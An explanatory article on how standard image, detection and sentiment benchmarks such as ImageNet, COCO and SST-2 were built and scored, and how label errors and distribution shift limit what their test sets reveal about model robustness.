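# Limitations of standard image, detection and sentiment datasets for testing robustness

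## What the standard datasets contain and how models are scored on them

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that labels what a photograph shows. An object detector also draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it labels. A sentiment classifier labels a piece of writing, usually a review, as favourable or unfavourable. Researchers compare such models on a few public datasets: ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for image classification, PASCAL VOC and COCO for detection, and IMDb, SST-2 and collections of Yelp and Amazon reviews for sentiment.

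Each dataset is split into a training set and a standard test set, both from the same source. The test set is held out from training and used to measure how often the trained model is right. A high score means the model will probably do well on more data of the same kind. Robustness, by contrast, is how well performance holds up when the inputs change, for example when a camera is replaced, fog comes in, customers start writing about another product, or someone alters an image to get it past a filter. How much we can learn about robustness from a standard test set depends on what it contains and what its score averages over.

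### ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10

The name "ImageNet" covers two collections. The larger is a database organised by WordNet, a lexical resource that groups English synonyms into concepts. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The smaller, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and was used in the annual ImageNet competition from 2012 onwards. "A model trained on ImageNet" typically means one trained on ImageNet-1k, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

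ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so most papers report results on the validation images, which serve as the standard test set.

In 2010 the organisers chose the classes by drawing concepts at random from the database and discarding the obscure ones. In 2011 they added a task that required locating the object, so they removed classes such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could make fine distinctions. There are now 120 breeds, and at 50 images per class they account for 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the motivation for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear", and adds that practitioners often have problems whose labels differ from these 1,000.

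The organisers sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. They also added words from the parent concept to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then looked at the candidate images beside a definition of the concept and marked those that contained it. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample for each concept, and the organisers used those votes to work out how much agreement the remaining images needed, which might be five voters for "Burmese cat" and fewer for "cat".

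The workers thus confirmed or rejected a label that a search had already proposed, rather than choosing among the 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that when a picture contains several objects, the search query typically determines which one is treated as the correct label, even if another object dominates the scene. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, though later re-annotation of the validation set found many more. The search also tended to return pictures in which the object is large. The labelled object fills 35.8% of the image in the average ImageNet-1k class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC.

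CIFAR-10 is much smaller and dates from 2009. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set holds 1,000 randomly selected images from each class, and the other 50,000 images are for training. The images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that other researchers had gathered by typing WordNet terms into search engines. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, that collection was retracted because it might contain sensitive content, but CIFAR-10 remains in use.

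The CIFAR-10 labellers had written instructions to keep an image only if they would be quite likely to give the class name when asked for a single basic category, and to reject it if two objects were about equally prominent. The instructions excluded line drawings but allowed unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects. The classes also deliberately omit some objects. The "truck" class includes only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither "truck" nor "automobile", so a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct label for them.

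### PASCAL VOC and COCO

PASCAL VOC grew out of a European research network and a competition that ran from 2005 to 2012. It covers 20 classes: people, six animals, seven vehicles and six household objects. The organisers collected the photographs from Flickr. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in their retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, that the training and validation parts of the 2012 edition together contain 11,540 images and 31,561 objects. People account for 10,129 of the objects and buses for 637.

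Everingham and colleagues had hoped to buy most of the annotation on Mechanical Turk, but the quality of the bounding boxes was too low. They used Mechanical Turk only to find images of rarer classes. Trained annotators drew the boxes over three to five days each year, following shared guidelines, and a second annotator checked every image. By the end, checking took around half of the annotators' time.

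COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, appeared in 2014. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) suspected that recognition systems coped well with what they call iconic views but struggled with other images. The top results of a search for "bike", for example, show an unobstructed bicycle in profile, near the centre of a tidy composition. To avoid such views, they also used Flickr but searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned cluttered scenes with many other objects. The dataset has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. An average image contains 7.7 objects from 3.5 classes. Only 10% of the images show a single class, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet's detection data and PASCAL VOC.

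The researchers who built COCO drew its candidate classes from PASCAL VOC, frequent English nouns and the words that children aged four to eight used for things around them. They then voted to cut the 272 candidates to 91, of which the 2014 release covers 80. The classes left out include "door" and "street sign", which were judged too ambiguous, and "shoe", because there were too many to outline. Eight Mechanical Turk workers looked for the classes in each image, and eight marked the individual objects with crosses. One worker then traced each object's outline, and three to five others checked it. The bounding boxes are derived from these outlines. The annotators still missed many small and partly hidden objects. Most published results now refer to a validation set of 5,000 images, in which *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) counts 36,781 original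 boxes.

### The review datasets

Stanford distributes the 2011 IMDb dataset as 25,000 "highly polar" film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The labels come from the reviewers' star ratings. Seven or more stars out of ten counts as positive and four or fewer as negative, so there are no lukewarm reviews. The reviews average around 230 words.

SST-2 consists of single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, about 19 words long on average. Its parent, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of 2013, reused sentences that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected for earlier research, and people scored the sentences and the phrases inside them. SST-2 drops the neutral sentences, and the "2" stands for the two remaining classes. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog post on this history, attributes part of the dataset's popularity to its place in GLUE, a widely used collection of language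 tests. As with ImageNet-1k, the test labels are secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, which has only 872 sentences.

Amazon reviews cover products, and Yelp reviews mostly cover restaurants and other local businesses. The labels in both come from customers' star ratings. Each dataset has several versions, which differ in size and have two, three or five classes, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) prepared three-class versions of both, each with 30,000 training reviews. Their Amazon data spans 29 product categories. Some of these sentiment datasets, especially IMDb and SST-2, are very similar, which matters when one is used to test generalisation from another.

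| Dataset | Year | Training / usual test part | Classes | Source | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 2012 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 images | 1,000 | Image search engines | Online workers confirmed the search term |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 / 10,000 images | 10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | Labellers with an instruction sheet |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 2012 | 5,717 / 5,823 images | 20 | Flickr | Trained annotators |
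| COCO | 2014 | 328,000 images in all; 5,000 for validation | 80 | Flickr, by pairs of objects | Online workers, in stages |
| IMDb | 2011 | 25,000 / 25,000 reviews | 2 | Film reviews | Star ratings |
| SST-2 | 2013 | About 67,000 phrases and sentences / 872 sentences | 2 | Rotten Tomatoes | Online workers |
| Yelp (Yuan and colleagues' version) | 2010s | 30,000 / 30,000 reviews | 3 | Customers' reviews | Star ratings |
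| Amazon (Yuan and colleagues' version) | 2010s | 30,000 / 38,905 reviews | 3 | Customers' reviews | Star ratings |

### Accuracy for images and reviews

A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction matches the label. The ImageNet competition mostly used a more lenient rule, top-5, which counts a model as correct if any of five predicted classes matches the label. Russakovsky and colleagues justify this rule by noting that a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the annotators meant. They found that both rules ranked the competitors in the same order. Top-1 has since replaced top-5 as the main measure, and Volkov and colleagues describe it as the most universally reported measure in visual recognition.

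Sentiment accuracy is calculated the same way, with either two classes (positive and negative) or three (with neutral added). Scores on the two versions are not comparable, since guessing yields 50% on a balanced two-class test and 33% on a balanced three-class one. A classifier trained on IMDb or SST-2 also cannot predict neutral, so on a test with 40 positive, 40 negative and 20 neutral reviews it cannot exceed 80%, even if it classifies every positive and negative review correctly. Yuan and colleagues excluded IMDb as a training set for their three-class tests for this reason. Anyone testing such a model on new reviews has to decide beforehand how to handle three-star ratings, and that choice can change the result more than the change of source does.

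### Box overlap and mean average precision

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the annotated one. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

IoU = area(predicted ∩ annotated) / area(predicted ∪ annotated)

If an annotated box measures 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the prediction is also 20 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 6,400, the union rises to 13,600 and the IoU drops to 0.47. PASCAL VOC requires an IoU of more than 0.5, so only the first prediction passes.

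This rule is stricter for small objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20. The box is off by about five pixels on each side, which they give as the average error of a human annotator, yet the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. The ImageNet detection task loosened the threshold for small objects for this reason. A detector's score on small, distant objects can fall just because its boxes are slightly off.

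The detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the score depends on how well these confidences sort right boxes from wrong ones. Suppose a set of photographs contains four dogs, and a detector returns five "dog" boxes:

| Rank by confidence | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First dog, IoU 0.92 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Second dog, IoU 0.78 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
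| 3 | First dog again, a looser box | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | Third dog, IoU 0.61 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | A cat | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real dogs found. The third box counts as an error because only one box can be matched to each object, so five boxes on one dog would count as one correct detection and four errors. The average precision for "dog" is the mean, over all four dogs, of the precision at the rank where the detector finds each one, with zero for the dog it never finds: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes. If cats were the only other class and the detector's average precision on them was 0.41, its mAP would be 0.55.

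COCO's main score repeats the calculation at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. In the dog example, all three correct detections still count at thresholds up to 0.60, two count from 0.65 to 0.75, one counts from 0.80 to 0.90, and none counts at 0.95. The corresponding average precisions are 0.69, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, and their mean over the ten thresholds is 0.43. The same five boxes score 0.69 under the PASCAL VOC rule and 0.43 under COCO's, so a detector's lower published score on one dataset is not evidence that it performs worse there unless both scores use the same rule.

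Two features of mAP matter for testing robustness. First, it weights every class equally, so in PASCAL VOC the 637 buses affect the score as much as the 10,129 people. Second, it combines several kinds of failure into one number. Missed objects, loose boxes, duplicates and false alarms all lower the score, although a missed pedestrian and a slightly loose box have very different consequences for a driver-assistance system.

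### How close models are to the ceiling

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate vision models, describes performance as saturated on ImageNet and on PASCAL VOC at the 0.5 threshold. Published results support this. In 2012 the winning ImageNet network, AlexNet, missed the label on 15.3% of images even with five guesses. By 2023 the best published models got about 91% of the validation images right with one guess. On CIFAR-10, an early convolutional network that Krizhevsky cites had an error rate of 11%, and the best later models are below 1%, or fewer than 100 images out of 10,000. PASCAL VOC scores had reached roughly 90 at the 0.5 threshold. On the two-class review datasets, the best accuracies were about 96% to 98%.

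COCO looks like the exception, with a best score of around 66 by 2023. Part of the gap to 100 comes from the scoring rule, since few boxes match a human outline to an IoU of 0.95, and part comes from objects that the annotators missed, which a detector loses points for finding. The practical ceiling on ImageNet-1k is also below 100%, because some labels are wrong and some pictures have several valid answers.

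When accuracy is close to 100%, small differences in score come from very few examples. A model that scores 97% on SST-2 misclassifies 26 sentences, and one that scores 98% misclassifies nine fewer.

### Distribution shift, corruption and adversarial inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A classifier trained on web photographs of chairs faces one when it has to recognise chairs in footage from a ceiling-mounted security camera, as does a film-review classifier that has to judge tweets about an airline. Data from the training source is in-distribution and data from another source is out-of-distribution, so both terms depend on a stated training set. The ceiling footage is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet-1k, but it may not be for a model first trained on hundreds of millions of web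 images, which may include similar views.

Corruption means degradation that doesn't depend on the model, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. A tester can add motion blur to an ImageNet photograph of a whippet and have the model label it again. The equivalent in text is a review with typing mistakes ("a wonderfull flim"). A corrupted test set is, strictly speaking, also a shifted one, but its items also exist in clean form, so any fall in the score is due to the degradation and not to a different choice of items.

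An adversarial input is made by searching for a change that causes a particular model to fail, while staying within a stated limit and leaving the correct answer the same. For an image, the limit might be that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes by more than 4. People still see a whippet, but the classifier labels it "container ship". In text, an attacker might try synonyms one at a time until changing "a thoroughly enjoyable film" to "a thoroughly pleasurable film" flips the predicted sentiment. The limit is harder to state for text, because replacing one word can preserve the meaning or reverse it.

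Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and y the correct answer. The standard test set estimates how often f(x) ≠ y for inputs from the original source. A test under distribution shift estimates the same frequency for inputs from another source. A corruption test replaces x with a degraded copy c(x) and counts how often f(c(x)) ≠ y. An adversarial test counts the inputs for which at least one permitted change produces an error. The first three tests measure average error, while the adversarial test measures the worst case among the permitted changes to each input. A model can therefore do well on the first three and still fail on almost every input in the adversarial test.

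### Why a standard test set cannot settle robustness

The standard test sets are large enough for their purpose. If a model has accuracy p on n independently drawn items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation images, the margin is ±0.26 percentage points. For one with 95% accuracy on the 872 sentences of SST-2, it is about ±1.4 points, or a dozen sentences, which is larger than the gap between many published models. The margin of error for average precision has no formula as simple, so Everingham and colleagues resampled the test images many times to see whether one detector's lead over another was larger than chance would explain.

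Accuracy on a single class has a much wider margin of error than accuracy on the whole dataset. Each ImageNet-1k class has 50 validation images, so at 90% accuracy the margin is more than 8 points.

All of this concerns the population from which the items came. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary views, such as an upright chair from the front, and on 60% of unusual ones, such as a chair on its side from above. If 5% of the test images are unusual, the overall error is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.75%. If half the views are unusual, as they might be for a robot that tidies rooms, the same classifier's error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5%. The error rises only because the mixture of views has changed. A larger sample from the first mixture would have estimated the 7.75% more precisely, but it would not have revealed the 32.5%.

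We also can't calculate the error rate on unusual views from the overall error alone. If 5% of views are unusual, an overall error of 7.75% is consistent with any error rate on them from zero to 100%, with the error on ordinary views falling from 8.2% to 2.9% across that range. A second classifier might err on 7% of ordinary views and 20% of unusual ones. Its error on the standard test set would be 7.65%, which differs from the first classifier's by 0.1 percentage points, within the margin of sampling error for 50,000 images. On a test set where half the views are unusual, it would err 13.5% of the time, less than half as often as the first.

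If annotators had labeled images by the kind of view, researchers could measure a model's error rate on unusual views separately. If 5% of a 50,000-image dataset were unusual, that would be 2,500 images, enough to measure a 60% error rate to within about 2 percentage points. In SST-2, 5% is 44 sentences, and the margin of error is over 14 points. Even a large dataset cannot measure errors under conditions its collectors never sampled. These include adversarial inputs, because random collection will almost never produce the particular pixel changes that make a given model fail.

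Lin and colleagues ran an early cross-dataset experiment with the deformable parts model, a detector from before the neural-network era. When trained on PASCAL VOC, it had an average precision of 29.6 on PASCAL VOC and 16.9 on COCO for the 20 classes that the datasets share, a drop of 12.7 points. The same kind of detector trained on COCO scored 19.1 on COCO, so only 2.2 points of the drop came from unfamiliarity with COCO's images. The other 10.5 points are the difference between the two detectors' scores on the datasets they were trained on. Most of that difference probably reflects how much harder COCO's small, partly hidden objects are for any detector. Without the second detector, the whole drop would have looked like a lack of robustness. The split is rough, because the two training sets differed in size as well as in kind.

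## Checking the labels before interpreting a drop

The comparison of PASCAL VOC with COCO treated every label in both datasets as correct. A correct answer counts as an error when its label is wrong, so if one test set has more wrong labels than another, the difference looks like a drop in the model's performance.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the correctly labelled images in two test sets and never matches a wrong label. If 5% of the labels are wrong in the standard set and 15% in a new one, it scores 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% on the first and 0.85 × 90% = 76.5% on the second. The whole 9-point drop comes from the labels. Now suppose the classifier was trained on data from the same source as the standard set and learned to repeat three fifths of that set's wrong labels. Its standard score rises to 88.5% and the drop grows to 12 points, although it recognises objects in the new set as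 well as before.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for errors. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model's predicted probabilities to flag items whose label looked unlikely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged item with examples of its original class and of the class the model predicted. If fewer than three workers thought the item belonged to its original class, the label counted as an error. In ImageNet-1k's validation set, 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images had confirmed label errors, and these made up 5.8% of the whole set. CIFAR-10 had 54 confirmed errors, or 0.5% of its test set.

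The procedure misses errors in images that the model did not flag. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16.0% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole validation set to almost 20%. But in more than half of these cases, the image also showed an object from a second class, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong. Excluding such images from both counts lowers the estimate to about 11%.

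Volkov and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2026 by relabelling all 50,000 validation images. Their new labels, called ReImageNet, come from seven annotators they had trained, who labelled related classes together in 97 groups. Before labelling a class, the annotators studied its images and wrote down what it contained, because many class names no longer fitted. The "tiger cat" class, for example, holds striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

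For each image, the annotators drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice immediately. They could consult suggestions from an object detector and from OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In a second pass, which was unfinished when the paper appeared, they reviewed the labels alongside suggestions from multimodal large language models, which also take images as input.

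| Result of relabelling | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, original among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, original wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, original not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid label among the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 images, so about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took research to identify, such as a snake whose label the annotators changed from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The annotators also found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels. That share depends on how thoroughly people look for additional labels, and four earlier relabelling projects put it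 between 11.0% and 21.6%.

A classifier that always named a correct object, choosing at random when an image has several, would score at most about 73% on the original labels, because it would match all of the labels in the first row and no more than half of those in the second. EVA-02, one of the best classifiers trained on ImageNet, scores 90.7%. Since only 87.9% of the original labels are valid, EVA-02 must give the same wrong answer as the label on at least 2.8% of the images, or about 1,400.

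### Why corrected labels help some models more than others

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid label. With the new labels, an answer counts as correct if it matches any valid label for the image, and this leniency accounts for part of the gains. The table shows results for eight of the ten models.

| Model | How it learned to classify | Original labels | New labels | Gain |
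|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95 | 77.04 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48 | 74.87 | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54 | 77.64 | 5.10 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Images matched with captions | 86.74 | 88.99 | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Comparison with labelled ImageNet images | 86.49 | 87.69 | 1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised on ImageNet | 87.07 | 88.23 | 1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised on ImageNet | 89.82 | 90.52 | 0.70 |
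| EVA-02 | Supervised on ImageNet | 91.33 | 91.38 | 0.05 |

The multimodal models gain 5 to 6 points, while the models that rely on ImageNet's training labels gain at most 1.2. An earlier study by the same group helps explain the difference. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of 625 classes and found 2,972 images whose original label was wrong but which had another valid label. Their figures imply that EVA-02 predicted the wrong original label for about 1,800 of these images (61%), and the multimodal model GPT-4o did so for about 1,130 (38%).

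Supervised models learn from training images that were found and labelled by the same process as the validation images. If the training images for "black-footed ferret" mostly show domestic ferrets, as the validation images do, a supervised model learns to call a domestic ferret "black-footed ferret" and is marked correct for it. Correcting the label turns those answers into errors, which offsets the points the model gains elsewhere. A multimodal model loses fewer points this way. Its score on the original labels was low partly because some of its correct answers were marked wrong.

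Northcutt and colleagues had observed something similar in older classifiers. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the validation set as a whole. But on the corrected images alone, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because every corrected label was one that a ResNet-50 had predicted and the workers had accepted, which favours models that resemble ResNet-50.

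The ReImageNet labels could have the same kind of bias, because the annotators saw suggestions from caption-trained and multimodal models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced some decisions. A small test by Kisel and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring models on 159 images of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02 from 73.6% to 80.5%. The multimodal model gained more here too, so the suggestions shown to annotators are unlikely to be the main cause of its larger gain.

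Multimodal models answer in words, which the tester has to match to a class. The way the tester asks the question can affect the score more than the labels do. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to reproduce a name from a list of all 1,000 classes, and 62.0% when it described the object freely and software picked the closest class name. GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing between the original label and three random alternatives, but 74.7% on the same images when choosing from all 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL's score rose from 63.5% to 77.0% when each request contained ten images of one class instead of a random mixture. A drop between two test sets means little unless the prompt, the matching method and the order of the images are the same for both.

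### Wrong labels in test sets derived from ImageNet

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet validation images and keeps their original labels. Wrong labels therefore affect both the clean and corrupted scores, and some of the errors cancel when a tester subtracts one score from the other. Test sets that take only the class list from ImageNet have new labels, and the errors in those labels do not cancel.

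Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of these errors without relabelling the images. They chose two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet-1k, they measured how often that shared answer contradicted the corrected labels, which is the rate at which both models are wrong together. On the derived test sets, the shared answer contradicted the label more often, and they attributed the excess to wrong labels:

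wrong labels ≈ (disagreement with the derived set's labels − joint error on ImageNet-1k) × number of shared answers

For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, this gives (14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 = 433 images. The other five sets tested with this method were ImageNetV2, which imitates the original collection; ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain artworks and drawings; ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions; and CounterAnimal, which shows animals against unusual backgrounds.

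| Test set | Images | Shared answers | Joint error on ImageNet-1k | Disagreement with labels | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 (68%) | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 (47%) | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 (75%) | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 (65%) | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 (64%) | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 |
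| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 (78%) | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out wrong labels on images where the two models disagree. The figures are lower bounds only if the models are wrong together equally often on ImageNet-1k and on the derived set. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because a misleading background or a lookalike that caused one classifier's error may well cause the same error in two more. In the table, the models also agree on only 47% of ImageNet-A images, compared with 64% to 78% in the other sets, which suggests that they behave differently there. If their joint error rate on ImageNet-A were twice the ImageNet-1k rate, the estimate would fall from 433 to 342. It would fall to 160 at four times the rate and to zero at 5.8 times.

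All six estimates can also count correct labels as wrong. The corrected ImageNet-1k labels accept any valid object, but a derived set may list only one label for an image that shows several objects. If both models name another object in the image, the method counts the listed label as wrong. Such cases probably make up part of the estimate for ImageNetV2, whose images resemble the original ones.

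The shared answers are still a good guide to which images to check by hand. They differ from the label on about 524 ImageNet-A images. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study spent an average of 67 seconds per image, so one person could review all 524 in about ten hours. If 433 labels are wrong, a model that is always right would score about 94% on ImageNet-A. This limit matters little for a model that scores 30%, but a good deal for one that scores 90%.

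### Missing boxes in the detection datasets

In object detection, the most common label error is a missing box. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled PASCAL VOC and COCO's validation images, along with KITTI and Cityscapes, two datasets of street scenes filmed from cars. First, three annotators took turns marking objects of a given class with dots, each adding any that had been missed. Annotators then drew a box around each marked object, and a second person checked it. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each object.

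| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Missing from the original | Missing under strict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 (+40%) | 16,219 | 2,685 |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 (+9%) | 3,654 | 761 |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 (+60%) | 22,710 | 961 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 (+5%) | 5,249 | 2,229 |

The strict criteria count only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class has a probability of at least 80%, based on the annotators' votes. On COCO, they cut the number of missing boxes by five sixths, to 7.3% of the original total. Many of the other additions are tiny or hard to identify, and some reflect a different labelling rule. COCO's original annotators could draw one box around a group, while the new annotators boxed every member, which raised the number of labelled carrots from 371 to 2,039 and books from 1,161 to 3,218. In KITTI, the original annotators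 labelled nothing inside "don't care" regions. The new labels are also incomplete. Experts who searched 600 COCO images estimated that the original labels missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%.

Six detectors trained on COCO's original labels all scored lower when tested against the new labels on the same images. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector (one told in words what to look for), fell from 56.9 to 52.1, and YOLOv8-L fell from 51.7 to 47.8. The ranking stayed much the same, with two pairs of neighbours swapping places. If a detector scores four or five points below its published COCO score on a new, exhaustively labelled dataset, the labelling alone could therefore account for the drop.

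The ranking did change on KITTI. With the new labels, RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI, fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Training on KITTI therefore appears to be a large advantage on the original labels but a handicap on the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO had been finding real objects that the original annotators left out, and that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to the original labels.

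COCO's errors also affect POPE, which tests whether multimodal models can tell if a given object is in an image and takes its reference answers from COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the answers for POPE's 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" reference answers were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The old reference answers thus favoured models that answer "yes" more often. After correction, InternVL2.5-26B, which answers "yes" 54% of the time, fell from first to tenth of 17 models on the main score. InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second.

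### Labels taken from star ratings

Northcutt and colleagues also estimated label error rates for two review datasets, at 2.9% for IMDb's test set and 3.9% for a collection of ten million Amazon reviews. The IMDb errors are the 725 of 25,000 reviews for which fewer than three of five readers agreed with the label. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, or 0.7% of the test set, and there was no majority for the other 552. In the Amazon collection, a majority agreed on a different label for about 1.6% of reviews.

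Many of these reviews have no correct label to restore, because the stars record a customer's overall verdict and the text may dwell on something else. Someone who loved a film might give it nine stars and write mostly about its weak ending. The label then reflects the reviewer's opinion but is hard to infer from the text. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) describes a classifier trained on hotel reviews from Booking and applied to about 160,000 from Tripadvisor. The reviews whose text and score disagreed tended to mix praise with complaints.

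Ratings and review text can disagree much more often than they do in IMDb, which excludes middling ratings. *Fault of Our Stars* (2026) reports a mismatch in 18.6% of a set of visitors' reviews. The mismatches mostly follow two patterns, named "Conservative Rater" and "Obligatory 5-Star", so they do not average out as random errors would. The 18.6% figure is not an error rate for IMDb, Amazon or Yelp, but it is a warning for anyone who builds a new test set from star ratings.

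A classifier with 97% accuracy mislabels 750 IMDb reviews, about as many as the 725 with disputed labels. The two groups may not be the same reviews, but some of the errors are probably disagreements about the label. SST-2's labels come from readers' judgements and IMDb's from star ratings, so a classifier moved from SST-2 to IMDb is tested on a different definition of "positive" as well as on longer texts.

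### A procedure for checking a drop

To find out how much of a drop comes from wrong labels, a tester can take two random samples from each test set, one of items the model got wrong and one of items it got right, and relabel them. Relabeling only the errors would bias the result, because new labels for those items can only raise the score. Relabeling the items the model got right can lower it, since some of those answers will match a wrong label.

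The people who relabel the items should not know the original label, the model's answer or which sample an item came from. In *Fault in your stars* (2017), annotators read app reviews and gave star ratings without seeing the customers' ratings. Penquitt and colleagues measured how suggestions affect annotators and found that, for kitchen objects in COCO, support for a class was 16.8 percentage points higher when the software had proposed it.

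Annotators need some help choosing among 1,000 classes. In a second round of labelling, Kisel and colleagues showed them four candidates for each difficult image: the original label, the first annotator's label and the predictions of two models. They shuffled the candidates and hid their sources. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with another label, for about half of the images. Even careful first-round labels can therefore need correction, and several independent judgements per item are safer than one. If a model supplies candidates, it should not be one of the models under test.

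If A is the score on the original labels, r the share of sampled errors in which the model turns out to be right, and w the share of sampled correct answers in which it turns out to be wrong, then:

corrected accuracy = A + (1 − A) × r − A × w

Suppose a model scores 90% on the standard test set and 70% on a new one, and the tester relabels 300 errors and 300 correct answers from each set. On the standard set, 30% of the answers marked wrong turn out to be right and 2% of those marked right turn out to be wrong, so the corrected score is 90 + 3 − 1.8 = 91.2%. On the new set the shares are 20% and 3%, which gives 70 + 6 − 2.1 = 73.9%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 17.3, with a sampling error of about 2.4 points either way, so label errors explain only a small part of the drop in this example.

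The calculation depends on random sampling. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), an audit of emotion labels in text, checked 180 items that had looked suspicious and 60 that had not. This mix finds errors efficiently but, according to the paper, does not give the whole dataset's error rate.

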